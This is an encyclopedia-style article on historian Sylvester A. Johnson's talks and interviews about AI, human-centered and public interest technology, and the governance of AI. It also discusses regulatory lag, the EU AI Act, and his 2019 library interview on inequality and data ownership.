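# Sylvester A. Johnson's talks and interviews on AI and the humanities

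## Who Sylvester Johnson is and what survives of his talks on AI

Sylvester A. Johnson is a historian of religion and race and a professor of Black Studies at Northwestern University. Since the mid-2010s he has lectured and given interviews on artificial intelligence (AI) for universities, churches and civic groups. Most of these appearances concern how AI affects people and the idea of a person. Johnson holds that engineers cannot settle such matters without the humanities, which include philosophy, religion, literature and history. Few of the talks exist in print. Some survive as recordings, and many survive only as a paragraph that the host published beforehand, so the evidence for what Johnson argued is much stronger for some talks than for others.

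### Career

Johnson studied science before theology. According to Virginia Tech's *Sylvester Johnson leads exploration at the intersection of technologies and humanities*, a profile by Travis Williams, he earned a bachelor's degree in chemistry and education at Florida A&M University. At Union Theological Seminary he earned an M.A. and a Ph.D. in contemporary religious thought, and an M.Phil. in systematic theology, the study of a faith's doctrines as a connected whole.

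The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) lists four books by Johnson. *The Myth of Ham in Nineteenth-Century American Christianity* (2004) studies race and religious hatred, and it won the American Academy of Religion's award for a first book. *African American Religions, 1500–2000* (2015) traces democracy, colonialism and freedom in the Atlantic world over five centuries. *The FBI and Religion* (2017), which he co-edited, covers faith and national security before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Religion and US Empire* (2022), also co-edited, concerns religion and American imperial power. Johnson also draws on theology in his writing about machines. Sacred Matters' *From Sophia to Silicon* appears alongside the opening of his essay on "spiritual machines," which begins with the apostle Paul. Johnson writes that Paul assured converts in Corinth of a respectable afterlife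 but accepted the Platonist view that material things, including the human body, could have no part in the eternal, spiritual realm.

Johnson worked at Northwestern until 2017, when he moved to Virginia Tech as a professor of religion and culture. He became founding director of its Center for Humanities, which officially opened in August 2018, and executive director of Tech for Humanity, a university-wide initiative on the human side of technology that began in 2019. In 2024 he held the Kluge Chair in Technology and Society at the Library of Congress. According to the American Folklore Society's *Nominate Chairs to the Kluge Center at Library of Congress Now*, the Library chooses scholars for Kluge chairs based on their intellectual accomplishment and ability to reach a broad audience.

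Published biographies disagree about his present post, mainly because old ones remain online. In July 2024, The Chautauquan Daily's *Sylvester A. Johnson to talk work on human-centered approaches to tech* (2024) still described him as a Virginia Tech professor. Northwestern University's directory entry, *Sylvester Johnson*, now lists him as Professor of Black Studies in the Weinberg College of Arts and Sciences. Center for Constitutional Rights' *Sylvester Johnson* gives him two further roles, as treasurer of that legal advocacy organization and as co-founder and chief executive of a company, the Corporation for Public Interest Technology. Social Science Research Council's *Sylvester Johnson* mentions only the company post, but nothing suggests that he has left the professorship.

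He is also writing a book on human identity in an age of "intelligent machines", his usual phrase for machines that perform tasks associated with human thinking. The Chautauquan Daily gave the title of a forthcoming book, presumably the same one, as *Do Robots Have Souls?*

### The Northwestern text-reading project

Johnson's interest in AI began with a practical project. From 2014 to 2017, he led 20 humanists and technologists at Northwestern who wanted a machine-learning system to help scholars work on a body of texts in early English. According to his official Virginia Tech biography, *Sylvester Johnson*, the team produced a successful proof of concept using named-entity recognition and topic modeling.

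This invented sentence, in the style of the period, illustrates the two techniques: "In 1602 Captaine Thomas Hale sailed from Bristoll to Guinea, where the people offer palm wine to their gods." Named-entity recognition finds the names in a text and sorts them by kind. Here it would mark Thomas Hale as a person, Bristoll and Guinea as places, and 1602 as a date. Over thousands of pages, this gives a historian an index of every passage that mentions Guinea and the people named nearby. Old spelling makes the work harder, since a useful index has to treat Bristoll, Bristow and Bristol as one town.

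Topic modeling needs many texts at once and usually ignores word order. The program treats each text as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words, each with a probability. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the mixtures and lists together account fairly well for which words occur in which texts. Words that tend to occur together end up high on the same list, so *sailed*, *captaine* and *ship* might top one list and *gods*, *offer* and *priest* another. A researcher then has to read the lists and name them, for example "voyages" and "worship".

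Suppose the passage around Hale's sentence is estimated to be 60 percent voyages and 40 percent worship, and *gods* has a probability of 0.001 in the voyages list and 0.02 in the worship list. The expected share of *gods* among the words in the passage is then (0.6 × 0.001) + (0.4 × 0.02) = 0.0086, or just under 1 percent. A scholar can use such numbers to find passages about worship in books that nobody has indexed for it, and then read them.

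Johnson told Williams that the project left him asking, "Could a machine read a humanities text and discuss insights with human researchers?" He wondered whether, if it could, thinking and reasoning would no longer be unique to biological humans. He says he became convinced then that technology is more than a technical matter.

The project could not have answered his question, because its system tagged names and sorted vocabulary but did not discuss anything. Virginia Tech's accounts also give no accuracy figures for the tagging. Language models now discuss texts with researchers, which answers the first half of the question. It settles the second half, whether such a system reasons, only if discussing texts requires reasoning, which someone could dispute.

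Stewart Varner, managing director of the Price Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed Johnson for the lab's podcast in Price Lab's *Episode 8*. They discussed Johnson's work in the digital humanities, the branch of the humanities that uses computing, and the place of the humanities in scientific and technical education. Varner's team found the conversation nearly impossible to cut to the usual length, so they released it in two parts. Price Lab Podcast's *Sylvester Johnson (pt.1)* runs for 27 minutes, and Price Lab Podcast's *Ep 8 • Pt 2 • Sylvester A. Johnson* (2020), released on October 20, runs for 24. The lab's summary gives the topics but not the arguments, and the episode page has audio but no transcript. On September 21, 2020, Johnson was the speaker at an online session of the lab's seminar, which survives as a calendar entry, Price Lab's *Mellon DH Seminar* (2020).

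### Human-centered technology and public interest technology

Two terms recur in Johnson's talks and job titles. One is "human-centered technology," by which he means technology that people design, regulate and judge by its effects on people, including the most vulnerable. He told Williams that advances in AI, synthetic biology and human-machine interfaces show that technology is social, cultural, political and economic as well as technical. He also wanted to widen the word "technologist" to include people who understand policy, equity and ethics.

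Public interest technology is work that directs technology and technology policy to the public good instead of private profit alone, whereas "human-centered" is a standard for judging the result. The term was in wide use before Johnson took it up. The *State-of-the-Field Landscape Survey* (2024), from Johnson's own company, Corporation for Public Interest Technology, uses a definition from the writers Tara Dawson McGuinness and Hana Schank: "the application of design, data, and delivery to advance the public interest". By that definition, a city office that redesigns a benefits form so that people can finish it is doing public interest technology, even if it writes no software.

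Others use the term more narrowly. The Community Foundation for Northern Virginia's *Public Interest Technology and the Public Good* (2021), a report on a webinar in which Johnson took part, ties it to technological expertise and often to under-resourced communities. Another speaker, Andreen Soley of the think tank New America, complained that government employs too few people with technical skills, and fewer still who also know policy. Johnson's quoted remark was about power. He said major decisions will increasingly come from "algorithmic machines working in concert with people". New America's *Executive Branch Announces $100M in New Funding for Public Interest Technology* lists the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense among the funders of public interest technology, along with several private foundations.

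In his opening statement to the 2024 survey, Johnson hoped to make technology more accountable by "expanding public interest technology more fully into the commercial space". The survey lists markets for such work, including independent evaluation of high-risk AI systems, data privacy, cybersecurity and technical education, and forecasts that regulation will be one of the strongest sources of demand. Johnson therefore has a commercial interest in a field that would grow with the regulation of AI. That interest is relevant to his arguments for governing technology, though it does not make them wrong. The survey itself warns of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language by companies that change little.

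### The talks and their records

Johnson was speaking about AI some years before Tech for Humanity existed. Chicago Humanities Festival's *Of Machines and Men* is the abstract of a talk from his first period at Northwestern. He planned to use interviews with developers to examine how humans and machines relate. The abstract is undated, but the most likely year is 2015, when the festival held a day of talks on the Northwestern campus. North by Northwestern's *Chicago Humanities Festival comes to NU with speaker Ta-Nehisi Coates* covered that day. Virginia Tech's *Can Robots Make Love?* (2018) survives only as the title of an April talk, with a subtitle about human identity and "the life of things".

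Recordings are the best evidence for the talks that followed. Virginia Tech's *Will intelligent machines become human?* (2019) has the video of a short public lecture in the university's HokieTalks series, with a rough transcript of its opening minutes. Johnson opens by saying that technology raises humanistic concerns as well as technical ones. He asks who will count as human once engineers build machines to behave like people, and how to protect the human status of people who are becoming part machine. He then turns to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which people address much like another person. The Lafayette Humanities Center posted the full recording of a 2021 lecture at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania, and Katsipoutis-Varkanis (2021) wrote the college's news report on it. A published interview with the Association of Research Libraries also survives, which Virginia Tech's *Sylvester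 Johnson on humanism in our technological age* (2019) dates to November 13, 2019.

Abstracts are weaker evidence because they predate the talks. The abstracts for *Could a Robot Feel Pain?* (Clarkson University, 2022), *Do Robots Have Souls?* (UCLA Center for the Study of Religion, 2022) and *Can Robots Feel Pain?* (College of the Holy Cross, 2023) share much of their wording, so they may describe one lecture that Johnson revised over time. The abstract on Clarkson's flyer, which still had a line of "Lorem ipsum" filler at the end, advertised a discussion of Achille Mbembe, a theorist of race, and of histories of racial domination. The UCLA abstract, for a lecture five weeks later, mentions neither. Johnson may have changed the lecture or only its advertisement.

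Little text survives from Johnson's appearances in 2024. He moderated a conversation on AI ethics between Latanya Sweeney, a pioneer of data privacy research, and Jennifer Anastasoff of the Tech Talent Project for a NorCal MLK Foundation symposium in California, according to the foundation's announcement, *2024 SIDGE Fireside Chat and Reception* (2024). He was also a speaker at that year's Conference on World Affairs in Boulder, held April 9 to 12 according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Conference on World Affairs sessions you don’t want to miss*. University of Colorado Boulder's *Sylvester Johnson* (2024) has his biography but no panel titles. In May he gave the keynote at a dinner of the League of Women Voters of Montgomery County, Virginia. League of Women Voters' *2024 League Annual Dinner* (2024) includes the title of his talk and a photograph of one slide. The full slide presentation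 on the same page is the League's account of its own work, not Johnson's presentation.

In April 2026 Johnson was the announced speaker for a lecture and workshop at a Unitarian church in Portland. The abstract, First Unitarian Portland's *2026 Sewell Social Justice Lecture* (2026), contrasts the threat state surveillance poses to civil liberties with the civic tools that cheaper computing gives ordinary people.

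A fuller written statement of his recent views appeared that June. *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”* (Styles, Williams and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the common safeguard of having a person check or override an automated system's decisions. Jameila "Meme" Styles, who founded the community research organization Measure, argues that a single official far from the consequences is badly placed to notice harm. She would ask who is close enough to recognize it early, whom the institution believes, and when those people get a say.

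Johnson signed the section on public accountability, where he argues that regulation usually arrives after an AI system is already being used in hiring, benefits or policing, when the harm has often spread. He says the people who write the rules also tend to be far removed from the people the systems affect, so the rules reflect the assumptions of powerful institutions. He wants community oversight with "genuine power to interrupt" a system, and considers technical expertise necessary but not enough.

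The essay's evidence supports some of this. Measure and the city of Austin held five meetings in 2025 and 2026 that drew about 409 residents, and the resulting briefs informed recommendations on the city's AI policy. Residents will evidently take part, and a city may use what they tell it. But Johnson also calls the communities closest to algorithmic harm "often the most capable diagnosticians" of it. Supporting that claim would require cases in which residents caught what experts had missed. A trial with thirteen community organizations might supply some, but its results were incomplete when the essay appeared. Johnson also doesn't say who speaks for a community whose members disagree.

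Northwestern University has announced another talk for January 2027, with the same title as the forthcoming book. The appearances below are those with a known or probable date. Johnson has made others, including a lecture in Charlotte on governing technology.

| Date | Venue | Subject or title | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2015 | Chicago Humanities Festival | Of Machines and Men | Abstract |
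| April 20, 2018 | Virginia Tech | Can Robots Make Love? | Title only |
| 2019 | HokieTalks, Virginia Tech | Will intelligent machines become human? | Recording, opening transcribed |
| November 13, 2019 | Association of Research Libraries | Humanism in a technological age | Published interview |
| September 21, 2020 | Price Lab seminar, online | No title listed | Calendar entry |
| October 2020 | Price Lab Podcast | Digital humanities; humanities in technical education | Recording in two parts |
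| April 21, 2021 | Lafayette College, online | AI and humanness | Recording and college news report |
| September 27, 2021 | Community Foundation for Northern Virginia, online | Public interest technology | Host's report with a quotation |
| March 23, 2022 | Clarkson University | Could a Robot Feel Pain? | Abstract |
| April 27, 2022 | UCLA Center for the Study of Religion, online | Do Robots Have Souls? | Abstract |
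| February 13, 2023 | College of the Holy Cross | Can Robots Feel Pain? | Abstract |
| 2024, probably January | NorCal MLK Foundation | AI ethics (as moderator) | Announcement |
| April 9–12, 2024 | Conference on World Affairs, University of Colorado Boulder | No panel titles listed | Speaker biography |
| May 14, 2024 | League of Women Voters, Blacksburg | How will AI change the future of humanity? | Title and photographs |
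| July 2024 | Chautauqua Institution, New York | Human-centered approaches to technology | Preview in The Chautauquan Daily |
| April 25, 2026 | First Unitarian Portland | AI as a tool for oppression and for resistance | Abstract |
| January 27, 2027 | Northwestern University | Do Robots Have Souls? | Announcement of a coming talk |

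## Talks on governing technology, 2019 to 2025

Johnson's idea of governing technology goes beyond passing laws. He told the Association of Research Libraries in 2019 that society needs humanists who can guide a technology's "design, implementation, regulation, and societal impact". He had made a related argument to a general audience at Virginia Tech that October, and he returned to the subject in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, he tried to put the idea into practice through a curriculum, a podcast, two summits and a company.

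### The campaign-launch talk

Johnson gave the October 2019 talk at the launch of Boundless Impact, Virginia Tech's fundraising campaign. Virginia Tech's Center for Humanities lists a video from the campaign on its media page, *In the News, Podcast, Videos, Talks*. Virginia Tech's short press report *Do You Trust This Robot?* quotes five sentences from the talk, which give his main claims but little of the reasoning that connects them.

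Johnson stood in front of a giant robotic hand on a screen and asked "What does it mean to be human in our world today" when machines do tasks long associated with people. His examples were giving directions and telling a bedtime story. Few people feel less human because a phone gives them directions. But much of the point of a bedtime story is that a parent is telling it, so a machine can supply the story and still leave out most of what the parent does.

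He then forecast that in 30 years, around 2049, humans will be "much more enhanced". The quoted forecast doesn't specify how many people will be enhanced or which abilities will improve, so either a modest spread of medical implants or a generation of genetically engineered children would fulfill it.

Johnson then asked how a democratic society can continue as AI, cybernetics and genetic engineering accelerate. "Innovation is happening so fast that it far outpaces our existing policies," he said, partly because people eager to release the next product usually aren't thinking about what it will do to society.

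Slow regulation does not by itself endanger democracy. The United States had cars for more than half a century before it required seat belts, and many people died, but elections continued. Johnson comes closer to explaining how slow regulation could endanger democracy in the libraries interview, where he says that machines are beginning to make decisions about people's lives. If a program decides who receives a public benefit and no legislature has set rules for it, some public power has passed to the unelected people who built it. If that is his argument, it is strong for AI systems that governments and large employers use, but much weaker for a brain-controlled arm, which isn't used to govern anyone.

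### Training a different kind of technologist

In 2019 and 2020, Johnson mainly proposed education as the remedy. In the launch announcement for Tech for Humanity, published in Augusta Free Press as *‘Tech for Humanity’ to ensure technologies serve humanity*, he said innovation was widening the gap between what is technologically possible and what may be good for society. He pointed to the university's planned Innovation Campus in Alexandria, less than two miles from Amazon's new headquarters. Engineers there would train computer scientists, and the Center for Humanities would help develop technology policy and AI ethics.

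That plan puts humanists beside engineers, but Johnson also wanted to change what an engineer is. In Travis Williams's profile for Virginia Tech, he broadened the term "technologist" to include business, human identity, policy and ethics, and said that technology leaders must come from many disciplines. Teaching engineers these subjects requires room in a crowded degree, while drawing leaders from other disciplines requires employers willing to put someone such as a historian in charge of a product.

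Leslie King's 2020 Virginia Tech feature, *Future-Proofing the Future*, gives more detail on the teaching. Johnson wanted "responsible technologists", whom he defined as people who care about, commit to or are involved with advancing human interests through technology. Caring is enough to meet that definition, but he expected more of students, who he said must understand equality, power and how institutions work. He argued that technology left to run "in accord with the status quo" will reproduce existing inequities, and that deliberate correction can produce fairer results.

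Johnson gave two examples. The first was a 2019 workshop called Algorithms That Make You Think, held by the Center for Humanities and the university's Center for Human–Computer Interaction. Historians, data scientists and community members studied how algorithms shut people out of decisions and produce unjust outcomes. The second was the Calhoun Discovery Program, which brought together undergraduates from ten majors and received time and money from companies. The Center for Humanities also worked with the university's legislative liaisons to reach lawmakers.

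The most durable result is a minor, which the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation gave $665,000 to create, with Johnson as principal investigator, according to Augusta Free Press' *Mellon Foundation supports creation of a new Pathways minor*. It has outlasted his time at the university. The minor requires 18 credit hours and starts with "The Skeptic's Guide to AI" and "AI, Creativity, and the Art of Being Human", according to Virginia Tech's current catalog entry, *Tech for Humanity (TFH) Minor* (2026). Electives include "The Politics of Internet Governance" and "Introduction to Science Fiction and Fantasy", so two graduates may know very different amounts about regulation. The catalog is good evidence that Johnson's idea became a course of study, but finding out whether it changes how graduates build or regulate anything would take a study of their careers.

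### Vox Humanities

Johnson also hosted *Vox Humanities*, a podcast from the Virginia Tech Center for Humanities. Its 13 episodes range well beyond technology, to subjects such as race in medieval Europe and Korean American adoption. Four cover subjects close to AI, but their published notes describe the guests and topics more than the arguments.

In November 2020 Johnson interviewed Aaron Brantly, a political scientist who led Virginia Tech's Tech4Humanity Lab, which studies how technology affects the human condition. Brantly researches cybersecurity from several perspectives, including human rights, intelligence and military defense. In 2021 Johnson talked with John Modern, a scholar of religion, about Modern's book *Neuromatic*, which traces how religion and brain science have shaped each other. The book is indirectly relevant to AI because people who compare machines with minds rely on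 some idea of what a mind is, and Modern's history concerns where such ideas come from.

Philip Butler, the guest on an episode that Audible dates to July 2023, was building an AI system himself. He teaches theology and "posthuman artificial intelligence systems" at Iliff School of Theology and founded the Seekr Project, described in the notes as "a distinctly Black conversational artificial intelligence with mental health capacities". His project is an alternative to waiting for regulators, since a community that distrusts a general chatbot could build its own. It is unclear from the notes what makes Seekr distinctly Black, which could be its training text, its manner of speaking or who controls it. The notes also contain no evidence on whether it helps the people who use it.

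Mxolisi Mavi, a veteran of South Africa's anti-apartheid movement, spoke with Johnson in January 2022 about the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to digital technology. Drastic inequality persisted in South Africa after its people won a multiracial democracy. This complicates the 2019 talk, in which the danger was losing democracy, because keeping democratic institutions may not be enough to produce the fair outcomes Johnson wants.

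In an episode from late 2020, Johnson talked with three designers of the T.E.A.R. Mask, a prototype pocket-sized respirator that protects the wearer from tear gas. The episode isn't about AI, but it gives the plainest example of what the initiative counted as human-centered design. A protester and a police commander would probably disagree about whether the mask serves the public, and calling it "human-centered" doesn't settle the dispute, since there are people on both sides.

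### ChatGPT and the two summits

Johnson commented on ChatGPT about two months after its release, in Virginia Tech's *Generative AI poised to change the way we live according to experts* (2023). He expected it to create new companies and services, and to significantly augment, if not replace, many jobs. The forecast about jobs is hard to prove wrong because it allows for both outcomes. He also warned that people would submit ChatGPT's writing as their own, causing trouble for copyright, academic testing and publishing, and that users' data would be "harnessed and accessed". People were already submitting its writing as their own when he gave the warning.

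His colleague Rishi Jaitly, a former Google and Twitter manager, was more hopeful in the same release. He predicted that automation would free people to be "more human". But he wanted policymakers to consider security when companies launch such tools, "not after the fact", which is close to Johnson's 2019 complaint.

On February 5, 2023, The Roanoke Times ran an article headlined "AI won't eat students' homework, Virginia Tech educators say, as questions abound". The Center for Humanities lists the article in its press coverage but gives only the headline, so it is unclear whether Johnson was one of the educators quoted.

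By then he was planning a summit. When he became associate vice provost for public interest technology in December 2022, he said he hoped that democracy would last and the world would become fairer "partly because of" society's technological choices (Virginia Tech, *Sylvester Johnson named associate vice provost for public interest technology*, 2022). He was more optimistic here than in the campaign talk, where he described technology mainly as a threat to democracy.

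New America co-hosted the summit in Arlington on June 29, 2023, with funding from the Henry Luce Foundation. Virginia Tech (2023) reported that more than 60 people from government, companies, nonprofits and universities attended. Christopher Harris of MITRE, a nonprofit that does engineering for government agencies, described the problem of war-crimes evidence on social media. Ukrainians were posting footage of the Russian invasion, and no one had settled what platforms should preserve or who should have access to it. This is a good example of rules lagging behind a technology, because footage that a platform deletes may be lost to a later trial.

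The keynote speaker, Shannon Raj Singh, a former human rights counsel at Twitter, recalled how prosecutors used cellphone metadata to build their case over a 2005 car bombing in Beirut that killed a former prime minister. She was uneasy about equating people with their phone data, saying, "Our phones are not us." Johnson moderated a panel on dignity at work in an age of automation, according to Virginia Tech's program (2023). Panelist Jen Pahlka, the founder of Code for America, also received the first Tech for Humanity prize.

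The main known result was another summit, held in 2024, on the role of data in securing human rights and dignity. New America's *Tech for Humanity Summit 2024* (2024) lists Johnson in the opening session. The prize went to Deborah Raji, who studies racial and gender bias in AI. Meme Styles, with whom Johnson later wrote about community oversight, was on a panel. The published accounts of the two meetings record discussion and new contacts, but no joint recommendations or policy changes.

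### The Charlotte lecture and the company

Of Johnson's talks on governing technology, the Phillips Lecture at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte has the fullest title, "Governing the Ethical Future of AI: Automation, Humanity, and Democracy". WFAE's *Religious Studies Phillips Lecture* (2025) gives the date as Monday, October 20, 2025. No recording or report of the lecture seems to be available, so its content is known only from announcements.

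The abstract from UNC Charlotte pairs AI with genetic engineering, as the 2019 talk did, but gives the benefits more room. It mentions help with diagnosing disease, tutoring and research, and the prospect of eradicating genetic diseases. It also raises the question of what will become of "the massive wealth that technology might create", which is absent from the quoted parts of the earlier talk. The description of society as caught between "god-like technology and fragile social institutions" echoes a well-known remark by the biologist E. O. Wilson. Johnson was to "suggest a possible way forward" for governing these technologies, drawing on his experience as chief executive of a public benefit company, but the abstract doesn't include his proposal.

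That company is the Corporation for Public Interest Technology. A public benefit company is legally required to weigh the interests of employees, customers and the public along with those of shareholders. In its 2024 survey, the Corporation illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's board had to consider what the offer was worth to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit company would also have had to consider the effect on the public, though the Corporation concedes that this does not guarantee protection against a hostile takeover.

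The survey's central proposal is to sell technology ethics as a service. One such service is the algorithmic audit, which examines what a system is optimizing, what data goes into it and how its outputs feed back into later decisions. This fits Johnson's broad sense of governing, because an auditor can act where no law exists. But an auditor hired by the customer has limited power. The survey assumes that police agencies will buy surveillance and predictive tools, and proposes helping them buy and use better ones. Two years later Johnson was calling for community oversight with the power to interrupt a system, which police departments are less likely to pay for.

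### Do rules lag behind technology?

The European Union's AI Act is a fair test of Johnson's claim because it is the most ambitious attempt to write rules early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament adopted it in March 2024. As the Corporation for Public Interest Technology explained that year, the Act treats systems used in hiring, credit scoring and school admissions as "high risk". Their makers must show that the systems comply before selling them, keep records, accept monitoring and temporarily withdraw any system that falls short.

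Those duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. A hiring system will not have to meet the rules until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Johnson's claim holds up well here, though most of the remaining lag is in carrying out the law, which Parliament passed in 2024.

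Governments elsewhere have moved faster. China issued interim rules for generative AI in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT appeared. The rules require generated content to "embody Core Socialist Values". Fast regulation is therefore not necessarily democratic, since a government that consults nobody can regulate very quickly. American regulators have sometimes needed no new law. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls count as "artificial" under an existing telephone statute, which effectively made them illegal.

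Some of the American delay is also deliberate. In June 2025 the Corporation for Public Interest Technology reposted an appeal against a Senate provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the provision two weeks later by a vote of 99 to 1, but Johnson notes further federal efforts to preempt or limit state rules in the 2026 essay by Styles and colleagues. The pace of innovation is a poor explanation for a missing rule when one level of government stops another from acting.

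A deeper objection is that early rules can be worse than late ones. David Collingridge set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but no one knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. This problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and it means that some delay gives people time to learn about the harm before they make rules.

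The AI Act's 2021 draft sorted systems by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT arrived during the negotiations, and legislators had to add a chapter on these models, which the draft had barely anticipated. The 2026 amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned, from December 2026, "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Legislators acted quickly once they could see the harm, but people had already been hurt by then, which is what Johnson objects to.

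Training humanists does little to reduce the lag in law. A degree takes about four years, and graduates need longer to reach positions where they can make decisions. Training could help sooner if graduates worked at companies, where they might change a product before any statute applied to it. They would need authority to do that, and the Corporation's survey reported in 2024 that more and more companies were eliminating their ethics departments.

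The humanities offer partial help against ignorance. A historian of housing discrimination has good reason to expect that a lending program trained on past decisions will repeat them, and can say so before anyone deploys it. That knowledge is less useful for predicting effects that have no precedent. The survey itself reports that audits often miss biases that users notice after deployment.

Collingridge himself advised favoring technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse, so that people can correct mistakes once they discover them. The 2026 essay comes nearer to this than the curriculum does. Jose Teran, who wrote its section on technical systems, proposes releasing AI systems in stages, with required pauses in which affected people can raise problems. A release could be halted because of their findings. This would work for a city's benefits software, which officials can switch off,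 but it would do much less for a model that anyone can download, because copies already released can't be recalled.

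## The 2019 interview on inequality, the humanities and libraries

The fullest published text of Johnson speaking about AI is his interview with the Association of Research Libraries, which represents 125 large libraries in the United States and Canada. Mary Lee Kennedy, then its executive director, asked him five questions in November 2019 to follow up on an AI ethics issue of the association's periodical. His answers range from prisons to library budgets but form one argument.

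### Inequality, machines and expendable people

Kennedy first asked which kinds of humanistic expertise matter most today. Johnson answered that radical inequality is the greatest challenge humanity faces, so people who study the human condition must also understand how social power works. He did not define "radical" inequality or compare it with war or climate change. His later examples involve wealth, race and prison, so he seems to mean that some people have so little money or standing that others can disregard them. The rest of his argument works even if inequality is a very serious challenge but not the greatest one.

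He then said that digital technology makes inequality worse. He said innovation brings "tremendous benefits" but also concentrates wealth on an unprecedented scale in societies with long histories of injustice.

Johnson also thought the technology was fundamentally new. "Machines have never before made decisions about our lives and our society," he said. That is too strong, because American mortgage lenders adopted automated underwriting software in the mid-1990s, and even before that, a computed credit score could get an application rejected. By 2019 the range of such decisions had grown, and Johnson mentioned finance, transportation and health care. A weaker claim, that machines now help decide far more about people's lives than they once did, is easy to defend.

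Kennedy asked whether consistent ethical practice could "future proof" humanity. Johnson replied with the history of American prisons. He said the United States treats millions of people as expendable, and the harm to poor people and racial minorities lasts for generations. Unless Americans change that political economy, he said, they will probably also treat people who have no place in an economy built on innovation as expendable.

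The reasoning seems to be that a society can retrain people whose work it no longer needs, support them, or push them out of sight. A country that has spent decades building prisons has the buildings and budgets to push people out of sight, and is used to doing so. The sociologist Loïc Wacquant offers some support for this in *Punishing the Poor* (2009), arguing that the United States expanded its prisons partly to control people whom a deregulated labor market had left insecure.

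Some evidence also counts against the prediction. The American imprisonment rate peaked around 2008 and has since fallen well below that level, while automation advanced. Johnson also expected machines to take over "high-end" work, and laid-off lawyers and programmers vote, give money to campaigns and know how to make a complaint heard. They would be much harder to discard than the people who fill prisons now. A more plausible form of Johnson's prediction is that a government could treat displaced workers as expendable without imprisoning them, by leaving them with meager benefits and no health insurance.

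He concluded from all this that humanists must govern technology as well as study it, and must lead efforts to reshape "a different possible future for capital". Historians can explain how institutions come to treat people as disposable, and ethnographers can show how democracy works in practice. This expertise is a good reason to include humanists but a weaker one to put them in charge, because the usual remedies for concentrated wealth are taxes, antitrust cases and labor law, which economists and lawyers know at least as well.

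Johnson's examples of progress included the financier Stephen Schwarzman's gift to the University of Oxford for a humanities center and Stanford's billion-dollar campaign for an institute on human-centered AI. Both depend on very wealthy donors, but he did not discuss whether scholars paid by such donors can freely criticize the concentration of wealth.

### The $100 trillion figure

In the interview, Johnson said economists expected digital technologies to add about $100 trillion to global gross domestic product (GDP) over the next decade. He said most of it would belong to a few companies in parts of the United States and China. The $100 trillion figure is the least reliable in the interview because he named no economist as its source.

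The likely source is a press release from the World Economic Forum (2016), which runs the annual Davos meeting. The Forum, working with the consulting firm Accenture, estimated that the "combined value" of digitization to society and industry could be $100 trillion over ten years.

GDP is the wrong term for that total, because GDP measures the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces, and the Forum also counted benefits that nobody sells. These included up to a million lives saved each year by autonomous vehicles and usage-based car insurance, and cuts in carbon emissions worth $867 billion. A year later, the Forum's *Consumer, Environment to Gain Most From Digitalization* (2017) estimated that benefits to society, such as better health and time saved, made up more than half of the value of digitalization. If that proportion holds for the $100 trillion, industry's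 share is less than $50 trillion. Some of that could be business that one company takes from another, which adds nothing to GDP.

Johnson's slip is understandable, since the World Economic Forum's *Accelerating Digital Transformation for Long Term Growth* describes the $100 trillion more loosely as additional value "for the world economy". Whether the figure is annual or a ten-year total matters because world GDP was only about $88 trillion in 2019. A $100 trillion rise in annual GDP from digital technology alone would more than double the world economy. If the $100 trillion is a ten-year total, it averages $10 trillion a year, or about 11 percent of 2019 output.

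The Forum's estimate also doesn't support Johnson's claim about who would get the money. The Forum expected society to gain more than business, though it warned that unequal access to digital skills could worsen inequality. Johnson may have been thinking of Kai-Fu Lee, the venture capitalist he had just mentioned. Lee's book *AI Superpowers* (2018) uses a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to world GDP by 2030, with $7 trillion going to China and $3.7 trillion to North America. That forecast does measure GDP, but it divides the gains among regions and doesn't estimate how much would go to a small number of companies.

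Recent income figures are better evidence for Johnson's general worry than the number he gave. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. If the full-year share is also below half, 2026 will be the first such year since records began in 1929.

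These figures do not isolate AI's effect. Labor's share also falls when profits rise in industries that barely use AI, or when more people work for themselves, because self-employment earnings don't count as employee pay. Labor's share is also a poor measure of the gap between rich and poor households, because a chief executive's salary counts as labor income while the dividends of a teacher's pension fund count as capital income.

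### Data monarchy and data democracy

Johnson took his contrast between "data monarchy" and "data democracy" from will.i.am, the musician and technology entrepreneur. As Johnson explained it, a few private companies control data and keep all the money it earns in a data monarchy, while people share in owning and selling the data in a data democracy.

In his 2019 essay for The Economist, *We need to own our data as a human right*, will.i.am called companies such as Facebook and Google "data monarchs". Copyright gives him rights over his lyrics, and he asked why the data he generates should be any different. He wanted the law to treat data as property, and he wanted companies to pay for it and to explain in plain language who can use a person's camera, photos and microphone. According to Information Age's *will.i.am predicts Data Independence Day*, he imagined a data democracy in which people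 own their AI as well as their data. He had a business interest in this future because he ran a company that sold AI voice assistants.

Payment would do little to reduce the inequality that worries Johnson. If a company with two billion users made $60 billion a year and gave all of it to them in equal shares, each user would get $30 a year. A real market would probably pay rich people more, because advertisers value their attention more. Poor people would have the strongest reason to sell and the least power to bargain.

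Privacy International, a campaign group, replied to will.i.am that people need rights over their data more than they need to own it. People usually give up control of what they sell, but they keep their data rights after sharing the data. Those rights also cover what companies infer, as when a company might guess a woman's income or how much she drinks from the websites she visits. She never possessed that guess, so she could not have sold it. This is a serious objection to the ownership model, though the two approaches can be combined.

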